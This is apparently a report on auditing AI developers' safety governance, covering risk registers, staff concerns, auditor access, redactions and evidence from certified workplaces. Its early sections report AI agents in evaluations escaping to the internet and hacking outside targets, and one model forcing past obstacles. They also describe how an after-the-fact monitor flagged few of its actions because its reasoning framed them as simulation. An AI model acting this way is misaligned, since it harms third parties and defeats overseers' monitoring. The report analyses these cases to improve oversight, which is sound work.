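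Anthropic's case looks more like an omission. Irregular had built the tests, and both companies believed the machines were offline. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also observes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", which is the kind of judgment that keeps a scenario out of a register.

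Anthropic had conducted a large security review that spring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort did not cover the company's model tests, especially those that outside firms ran, and for these Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense.

| Organization | What its own account establishes | What only an audit could show |
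|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It knew of the risk and had safeguards, which agents got around | Whether anyone had tested the safeguards against models this capable, and whether the warnings changed any risk record |
| Anthropic | It wanted the machines offline and did not know that they weren't | Whether the connection was a listed risk, and whether Anthropic or Irregular was responsible for checking it |
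| AISI | It allowed internet access on purpose and had accepted the risk | Who had accepted it, and what was supposed to make them reconsider |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents in the OpenAI incident had done and why. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. An auditor of the risk register would instead want to know what managers had written down before July.

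Specialists might not have supplied the missing entry. AISI describes open internet access during such tests as common practice, so an expert list from 2025 could easily have had the same gap. Hazard analysis would have been more likely to find it, because analysts consider what happens if a barrier fails even when nobody expects it to.

An auditor who read a sample of Anthropic's test records would probably have found nothing. The company first searched 141,006 test runs, and six of them belonged to the three incidents it found. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Asking an engineer to open a public web page from inside a test machine would have been far more effective. This takes a minute, and on a machine with the faulty setup it would have exposed the problem at once. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the configuration before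 every test and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. An auditor at OpenAI would have needed something like the escape test, because a simple attempt to open a web page would probably have failed and made the machine look secure.

Anthropic's September assessment shows how hard it is to be sure that a search has found everything. The company's first search missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer exposed a gap in the company's own search, which modestly supports outside review. The gap is also a reason for some caution about METR's 31 August report that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

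The assessment also describes a safeguard that would have looked fine in a register. Anthropic has an automated monitor that reviews its models' actions after the fact. When the company ran the monitor on the record of Claude Mythos 5's attack, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A walkthrough would have confirmed that the monitor existed and that staff used it, but to find the weakness, an auditor would have had to run a similar case through it. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly real and had no solution within its limits.

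Some omissions from a risk register begin as ordinary product decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure instead of forcing its way past obstacles. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. An auditor could ask whether anyone recorded the choice as a risk at the time, with an owner and a review date.

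## Whether staff concerns reach the people who decide

Someone at Larkspur may know about a danger that isn't in the company's risk register. The reviewer who wanted to delay Heron knew what was wrong with the biology filter. Larkspur's escalation path determined whether that knowledge affected the launch.

### Following one objection to its end

An auditor starts by listing the ways staff can raise concerns. At Larkspur, they can tell a manager, write to the safety committee, use an anonymous hotline or contact a director. She asks a dozen employees where they would take a serious concern. If most name a trusted colleague with no formal role, the official channels probably matter less than the company thinks. With the board's permission, she can also send a test message through the hotline and see who answers it.

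Then she traces real cases. Suppose the records of the reviewer's objection look like this:

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | The reviewer tells her manager that Larkspur should not launch until engineers close the gap | Email |
| 1 April | The manager sends the safety committee a list of open issues, which includes the gap but not her objection | Committee papers |
| 2 April | The committee recommends release | Minutes |
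| 6 April | Customers get Heron | Server log |
| 14 April | The reviewer asks what happened, and her manager forwards her email to the committee's chair | Email |
| 16 April | The chair replies that the committee had considered the gap | Email |
| 17 April | The manager marks the case as closed | Register of concerns |

The committee knew about the gap but didn't know that someone who understood it wanted to wait. The manager may believe that he passed the message on. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the wording at each step with the original email, because checking only whether the committee knew about the gap would find nothing wrong.

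She should also compare how long a response took with how soon the decision was due. The reviewer got an answer in 17 days, which would be quick for a complaint about training but was too late for a launch a week away.

The process was badly designed because it let the manager close a case about his own handling of an objection. Developers' processes can have the same flaw on a larger scale. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The auditor lists who closed each of last year's cases and checks whether any of them had made the decision in dispute. She also asks the people who raised the concerns whether they think those concerns were resolved.

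Like a folder of sign-offs, the register of concerns contains only what somebody put there. So the auditor also works backwards from incidents, asking who noticed each problem first and whom they told. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet access by the company's agents, weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The team might never have thought of this as a "concern", and a search of a whistleblowing system might not have found it.

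### Few reports can mean safety or fear

Larkspur's channels received six reports last year. The register would look the same whether staff had reported six of eight serious concerns or six of sixty.

Research in other fields gives some reason to worry when staff report few concerns. *Learning from mistakes is easier said than done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that better-led hospital teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to discuss them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Well-run companies may have both more reports and less legal trouble, so neither study shows that collecting more reports makes an organization safer.

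An anonymous survey can separate the two explanations for Larkspur's six reports by asking whether people had a serious safety concern in the past year and, if so, whether they reported it. Suppose 150 of the 200 employees answer. If six had a concern and five reported it, the low count is reassuring. If 45 had one and only five reported it, staff are keeping most of their concerns to themselves, and the auditor needs to find out why. She should be careful about the fifty who didn't answer, since people who distrust the company may also distrust its surveys.

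Other evidence can support the survey. If most reports are anonymous, or staff go to a regulator before trying anyone inside, they probably don't trust their managers. If the incident log is full of near misses but the six reports are all about minor matters, people may be reporting only what feels safe. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists similar signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use and that lead to appropriate action.

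### Looking for retaliation

Few managers write down that they punished someone for speaking up, so the auditor can look for signs of it by comparing people who raised concerns with similar colleagues on ratings, pay, promotions and changes of role over the year or two afterwards.

Suppose twelve people at Larkspur raised concerns under their own names, and five of them got a poor rating at their next review. Across the company, 15% of staff get a poor rating, so an auditor would expect about two of the twelve to get one. The chance of five or more by luck is about 2.4%, which justifies a closer look but doesn't prove retaliation. Some of the five may have had poor ratings before they spoke up, or may have worked for a manager who rates everyone harshly.

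Subtler penalties won't appear in pay records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects whistleblowers, counts ostracism, withheld training and bad references as retaliation. At an AI company, a researcher could also lose computing power for her experiments or be left out of reviewing the next model.

The auditor should contact everyone who left the safety teams in the past two years, including people who seemed to leave happily. She should ask what concerns they raised before they left and what answer they got, and she should read their exit agreements.

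### What the law requires

California and Illinois have nearly identical rules for AI companies, while the EU relies mostly on its general whistleblower law.

| | California (SB 53) | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
| People protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The same | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, former workers and job applicants |
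| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | The same danger, or a violation of the Illinois act | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Anonymous reports inside the company | Large developers must allow them | Large developers must allow them | Each country decides |
| Reply | A monthly update on the investigation and any action | The same | Acknowledgement within seven days, then feedback within three months |
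| Who else must hear | Officers and directors at least every quarter, except those the report accuses | The same | No equivalent duty to inform directors |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include help with a biological weapon, so Larkspur's reviewer could probably use the anonymous process in either state. If she had used it on 30 March, her first update would have been due around the end of April, and the directors might not have heard about her objection until June. Larkspur could have met every deadline and still launched Heron before anyone with the power to stop it had read her objection. A company that wants objections to affect releases needs a faster route than the law requires.

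The laws also differ in how hard it is to prove retaliation. In California, an employee must show that her report contributed to the way the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In the EU, once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer can justify its action. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no similar rule. Its civil penalties don't cover breaches of its whistleblower section, and the yearly audit it will require from 2028 doesn't have to examine that section. But Illinois's general whistleblower law also forbids retaliation against people who report violations of the act. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

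California's process has weaknesses an auditor can look for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't define the "reasonable" process it requires, leaves out contractors, and doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only a few employees can use the channel, it may be easy to guess who wrote a report. At Larkspur, the auditor could ask who can access the hotline's technical logs. The institute also notes that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

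Staff in Europe can bypass the company. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes a secure inbox at the EU's AI Office where people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. EU law also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, which California's law doesn't explicitly do. However, EU protection requires a suspected breach of the law, so someone who thinks a legal release is dangerous may have a stronger claim in California.

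### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025) reported that OpenAI had published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but had not made them public, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic had described its three main channels for safety concerns and promised to share more. The Information later reported that OpenAI had adopted a new whistleblower policy, following similar steps by Anthropic. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, which has such protections.

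A policy shows only that a channel exists. *AI Companies*, published by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblower protections, compares six developers and lists none that publishes the outcomes of reports. A developer could disclose, without identifying anyone, how many concerns it received, how long they took to reach someone with authority, and how many changed a decision. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information about the reports the office has reviewed, but a low number would not necessarily be good news.

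### What a resignation proves

Former employees can say things that current employees won't, unless the company makes speaking out expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. It dropped the policy after the requirement became public. While the policy was in force, silence from former employees was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

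The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They wanted anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent organizations. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. California's law now partly addresses this gap by covering some dangers that involve no illegal activity.

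On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly, and wrote that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger.

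David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though not that he was right. His account also suggests that senior people already knew of the general concern, shared it and carried on. If so, the problem was what they decided to do, and a better hotline wouldn't have solved it. A better hotline also wouldn't have resolved the concern behind the July 2026 letter, in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, because senior people already shared it. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic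 co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Robinson's criticism may have more to do with escalation, because someone who led the writing of safety reports probably could have seen whether concerns reached those reports. But "broken" could describe several failures. An auditor at OpenAI would ask Robinson for specific cases and trace them through the records. Without those cases, the resignation is a strong reason to investigate the company's channels but doesn't show that they failed. A lack of resignations would prove even less, since people may stay for the money or because they think they can do more good inside.

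### What nuclear plants have learned

US nuclear plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Workers log faults and mistakes, often thousands a year at a single plant, in a *corrective action program*. Anyone who doesn't trust a manager to deal with a problem can go to an *employee concerns program*. Its staff work outside the chain of command, investigate the concern, protect the person's identity as far as they can, and tell the person what they found. Workers can also go straight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which bases inspectors at the plants. The NRC encourages employee concerns programs but doesn't require them, and it can fine a plant for retaliation.

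Having a program for staff concerns doesn't guarantee that it works. The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut already had one when the NRC concluded in 1996 that the plant had mishandled safety concerns and failed to protect people who raised them. All three reactors were shut down at the time, and before any could restart, the NRC required the owner to write a new plan for handling concerns and hire an independent team to oversee it. The first reactor restarted in July 1998. By then, managers probably understood that the problem mattered, but no AI regulator has comparable power to keep a developer's models offline until its staff feel free to speak.

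The evidence on safety-culture surveys is moderately encouraging. Morrow, Koves and Barnes compared survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 U.S. nuclear plants with measures of how safely each plant ran (*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, 2014). Plants where staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to perform better at around the same time, but the link with later performance was less consistent. A plant's recent record may also affect how its workers answer, so the survey could partly reflect problems that everyone already knows about.

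Organizations that survey their own staff may get flattering results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office criticized the methods that contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites had used to assess whether their workers felt free to raise concerns. It also found that the department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in twenty years.

An average can also hide a team that is afraid to raise concerns. In March 2016 the NRC warned the operator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee about fear of retaliation in one department, operations, which runs the reactor. At Larkspur, 190 of the 200 employees might be comfortable raising concerns while the ten who review Heron's safeguards are not. The company would still score 95%. The auditor should therefore look at that team's answers separately, and interview its members if the team is too small for a survey to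 keep them anonymous.

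## What auditors may see and what they may publish

Suppose a survey suggests that the ten people who review Heron's safeguards are afraid to speak up. The auditor asks Larkspur for their messages, any legal advice their manager got before closing the reviewer's case, and the test report that started the argument. Larkspur's lawyers have a different reason for withholding each item, and some of those reasons are good.

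An auditor's contract may forbid her to publish what she found, even if the company let her read everything. If she publishes only her conclusion, readers have to take her word for it. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR generous access to read material but set strict limits on what it could publish.

### Why companies withhold records

*Legal privilege* protects confidential messages between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A US company that shows such a message to an outsider usually gives up the protection, so people who sue the company can demand the message too. Congress has exempted banks from this rule when they show privileged papers to federal examiners, but no such exemption covers a developer that shows them to METR or an accounting firm. The privilege doesn't cover the facts in a message, so the auditor can still ask engineers when they closed the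 gap. Larkspur can also give her a log with the date, author, recipients and general subject of everything it withholds. She still wouldn't know whether a lawyer had warned the chief executive that releasing Heron would break the framework. She would also struggle to detect a company copying a lawyer into sensitive conversations so that it could withhold them, although a sudden increase in log entries in the week before a launch would be a clue.

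Trade secrets need a different kind of protection from model weights. The weights of a large model fill a huge file, which is hard to copy without leaving traces, while a good idea about training may fit in a sentence. RAND points out that such insights are compact, widely applicable and easy to pass on, and that a leak could erase a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. If the auditor reads about one on Larkspur's premises, on a company laptop that can't send files, she can still remember it after she leaves. Larkspur therefore has to choose auditors it trusts and restrict where they may work next, which shrinks an already small pool of specialists and gives the company a say in who audits it. Larkspur can probably also read the auditor's notes on the laptop, so she should keep the names of confidential sources somewhere else.

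A governance auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights. She can query the model through a restricted connection, and watch an engineer calculate the weights' hash to confirm that customers use the same version. But she can't examine the model's internals herself, and she has to trust what the engineer's screen shows.

Customer conversations and personnel files contain personal data. Larkspur can replace each name with a code that stays the same in every file, so the auditor can compare the later ratings of people who raised concerns without knowing who they are. The company could leave an awkward case out of the coded files, so she should check the number of records against the payroll. Codes offer little protection in a team of ten, because a job title or start date may identify someone.

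*Hazardous detail* should be withheld permanently more often than any other category. A working route around Heron's biology filter could help an attacker, whoever publishes it. Larkspur could have a biologist with a government security clearance read the full results and explain them to the auditor, but few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and the auditor would be relying on a judgement she couldn't reproduce. A governance finding needs little of this detail. She can publish how long the reviewers took to find the gap, that the committee knew about it, and that engineers closed it on 5 May.

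Evaluators have to show that they can keep secrets. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. New staff practise deflecting mock questions about sensitive matters. Such rules make it easier for a company to share confidential information, but they also limit what the public learns. Outside official publications, METR's staff should not use private information to make general comparisons between developers. They also avoid confirming that they lack access to something, because that would help a listener work out what they do have access to. Readers therefore can't infer much from METR's silence about a company.

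### Checking summaries and settling disputes

If Larkspur won't hand over originals, it can write summaries and let the auditor check some of them against the originals. She should choose which ones only after Larkspur has finished writing, so nobody knows in advance which they will be. Suppose 10 of 200 summaries leave out something damaging, and she checks 20 at random. She has about a 34% chance of picking none of the ten. If she finds one, she has good grounds for demanding every original, which gives Larkspur a reason to write every summary honestly.

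The company and the auditor may disagree about whether a passage is really too secret to publish. They could agree beforehand on an outside referee, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, who reads both versions and decides within a fixed time. Judges already read disputed documents in private for similar reasons. A referee adds delay, could leak the material, and may defer to the company too readily, since few outsiders can tell how much a training detail would help a competitor. But without a referee, the company has the last word. Anthropic, for example, had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment that METR published in November.

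### Whether directors will write less down

Giving auditors full access to board minutes could also leave little in the minutes worth reading. Directors may be less willing to ask whether a model could kill people if someone outside the room will read the question. If an auditor can read the minutes, and perhaps quote them, lawyers may advise the board to keep them short.

In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed then began publishing each one five years after the meeting. The economists Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared discussions before and after the change and found signs that members became both more disciplined and more inclined to conform, though the gain in discipline seemed larger. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because the Fed kept recording its meetings, whereas a company's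 directors can stop writing things down.

But directors also have a reason to keep good minutes. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. The minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety, which counted against the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so minutes that record nothing about catastrophic risk might count against their directors in a similar lawsuit.

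A reasonable compromise would require minutes to include the papers the directors read, the decision, its conditions and any unresolved objection, without quoting anyone. The auditor would read the minutes at the company's offices and would not attribute remarks to individual directors in her report. She should also read minutes from before the first audit. If the older minutes run to nine pages and the recent ones to two, the worry that audits lead boards to record less was justified, and she can report that.

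### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much what auditors see can differ from what they publish. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and staff use of AI.

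*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. For example, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model became available to most employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup in October 2026, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

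Readers can see part of the basis for this estimate. On Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Analyzing the data in other ways gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence that readers can't see.

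METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Anthropic's public August risk report acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

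The public wording was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out a doubt relevant to METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report could not have discovered the omission, which is a good reason to let auditors compare summaries with originals.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them.

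Readers did see some weak evidence. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, the average estimate among staff was that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, gave a similar explanation and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

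A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December, calling the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He recognized the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, and argued that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

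Anthropic's reason for not publishing is plausible. RAND's account of how easily research insights spread supports it, and a company that wants the industry to slow down shouldn't publish information that would help it speed up. This is a weaker reason to refuse Byrne's request, because members of Parliament don't train models. Still, every new reader adds some risk of a leak, and a parliamentary committee may have less practice than METR at keeping technical secrets.

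### What four companies disclosed under common terms

METR had tried a broader arrangement earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about capabilities and safeguards. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose.

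Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes the result as a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four companies. According to METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report.

When several companies are audited under the same terms, it is easier to judge one company's refusal to let something be published. If three companies let METR publish how they monitor their agents and a fourth claims that the same information is a trade secret, METR has a strong argument against that claim. But a report that summarizes findings across several companies can make it harder for readers to tell which company has a particular weakness.

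### What readers can check

An auditor may be well informed and free to state her conclusion while readers remain unable to check it, as METR's work shows:

| Work by METR | Could METR see the evidence? | Could METR say what it found? | Can readers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Yes, including models' written reasoning | Its conclusions, plus the private evidence each company approved | Partly |
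| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Mostly, though Anthropic could decline requests | Its main conclusions, but little of the best evidence | Only the benchmark analysis and some weaker evidence |

Readers can still learn something from a conclusion they can't check if they trust the auditor, and METR has a reputation to protect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the November assessment led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. They changed their minds largely because they trusted METR, and METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

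Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field isn't ready for this kind of trust. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. A financial auditor can keep a client's invoices private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them, but experts disagree about what the evidence on AI risk means, so more of them need to see it.

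Evaluators can at least specify what is missing. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed what METR had redacted, such as longer extracts from the model's written reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published two versions and an appendix explaining how they differed.

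Evidence a company leaves out of its report is harder to notice than a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no blacked-out passages, and Anthropic did not ask METR, which reviewed the report, to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on private tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

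### Finding out whether redactions hide bad news

Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR published unwelcome conclusions, including one about the difference between the public and private versions of the August report. The redactions could still hide evidence that would lead another reader to a worse conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it.

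An outside reviewer could start by comparing the full and redacted texts. METR did this for one of Anthropic's own reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and judged the redactions justified on balance. The reviewer for the November assessment should be someone other than METR or Anthropic.

To check whether Anthropic removed passages because they were unfavorable, a reviewer would need to rate how useful each passage would be to a competitor, and then compare passages with similar ratings. Counting the unfavorable passages removed wouldn't be enough. Evidence that a company's research is speeding up may worry the public and also help competitors, so even an honest company would remove a lot of it. Suppose 60 passages are about equally useful to competitors, and half of them make the company look worse. If the company removed 24 of those 30 but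 only 15 of the others, it would need to explain the difference. If it removed about the same number from each half, commercial secrecy would be the more likely motive.

This comparison would leave out anything Anthropic refused to show METR, so the reviewer would also need a list of the requests the company declined, with its reasons.

Secrets about training lose much of their value as competitors catch up, so the parties could also agree to publish the removed passages after a year or two, apart from any that remained dangerous. METR could publish a hash of the full report now so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered it. Byrne's committee could get an answer sooner if it had a confidential copy of the full report and a technical adviser whom Anthropic did not choose. It could then compare the full and published versions and tell the public whether the missing evidence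 pointed to a faster speedup than METR reported.

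## Whether certified and audited workplaces have fewer accidents

Most people who read an AI audit will never see the evidence behind it, but they can look at whether audited workplaces were safer in industries that have used audits for decades. Most of the larger studies find that injuries fell further at certified firms than at similar uncertified ones, often by 10 to 30%. It is much less clear how much of the difference the audits caused.

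### Why a simple comparison misleads

Even if certified factories had 20 injuries a year per thousand workers and uncertified factories had 30, certification might not have prevented any injuries.

Safer firms may be more likely to apply for certification. *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from the certification company LRQA, points out that safety certificates require only a management system that meets the standard, not any particular level of safety. A careful firm already has most of such a system, so certification costs it less.

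Firms may also apply for certification after a bad year. A factory that averages ten injuries a year might have sixteen in an unlucky one, which frightens its managers into applying. If it has ten again the next year, certification appears to have cut injuries by 38%, though the drop would have happened anyway.

Finally, certified firms may report injuries differently. Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, testified to Congress that the government's main injury survey captures an estimated 40 to 70% of cases. If a firm went from recording 70% of its injuries to 56%, its figures would show a 20% fall with no change in safety. A firm that takes safety more seriously may also start recording injuries it used to ignore, which could make its injury figures rise even if it became no more dangerous.

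The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes instead of levels. If injuries fall from 20 to 14 at certified firms and from 20 to 16 at similar uncertified firms, the certified firms have 12.5% fewer injuries than the comparison predicts. Lasting differences between the two groups cancel out. But if a new manager replaces the dangerous machines and applies for a certificate in the same month, the method attributes the effect of the machines to the certificate. It also can't correct for a change in reporting.

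### Certified workplaces in the United States

The best American evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' private records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data. BSI, a certifier, puts the sample at roughly 300 certified workplaces.

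Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. In an earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard over the next two years, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022). A rush to certify after a bad year is therefore unlikely to explain the results. After matching each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

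*OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers and also found an improvement, but it counted violations of safety rules instead of injuries. Two years before certification, these firms already had about a seventh of their industry's violation rate. A company with 10,000 employees would average one violation every eleven years at that rate, which leaves little room to improve. The study chose comparison firms with similar profits because collecting safety records for every listed manufacturer would have taken too much work. The number of recorded violations also depends on how often inspectors visit.

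Even so, the study found that safety improved while firms were preparing for certification, but sales growth picked up only after they had the certificate, which suggests that customers were responding to the certificate itself. The gains were also larger at companies that spent more on research and at those that kept less inventory as a buffer against disruption. Some accident theorists expect complex, tightly connected operations like these to have accidents whatever managers do. The finding gives AI developers, which are both complex and research-heavy, some reason for hope, though a drop in rule violations doesn't show that certification can prevent a catastrophe.

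Certification for something other than safety seems to reduce accidents less. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. Injury rates declined slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, so the injury comparison covers only the companies in each group that survived.

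### The Canadian programs

Canada's certificates have been studied more thoroughly. To earn the *Certificate of Recognition* (COR), a firm volunteers for a safety audit and usually needs a score of at least 80%. Researchers at the University of British Columbia have compared certified firms with similar uncertified ones in several provinces. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) covers Alberta, and *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) covers Ontario. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) covers a newer Ontario scheme in which firms work through a series of safety topics.

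| Program | Participating firms in the study | Lost-time injuries, relative to similar firms | Little or no clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta COR, 2000–2015 | 14,377 | 14% lower | Oil and gas; forestry; small employers' version |
| Ontario COR, 2009–2020 | 346 | 28% lower | Firms outside construction; small firms |
| Ontario's newer program, 2016–2024 | 1,680 | No clear change; 9–11% lower without Covid-19 claims | Healthcare; construction; smaller firms |

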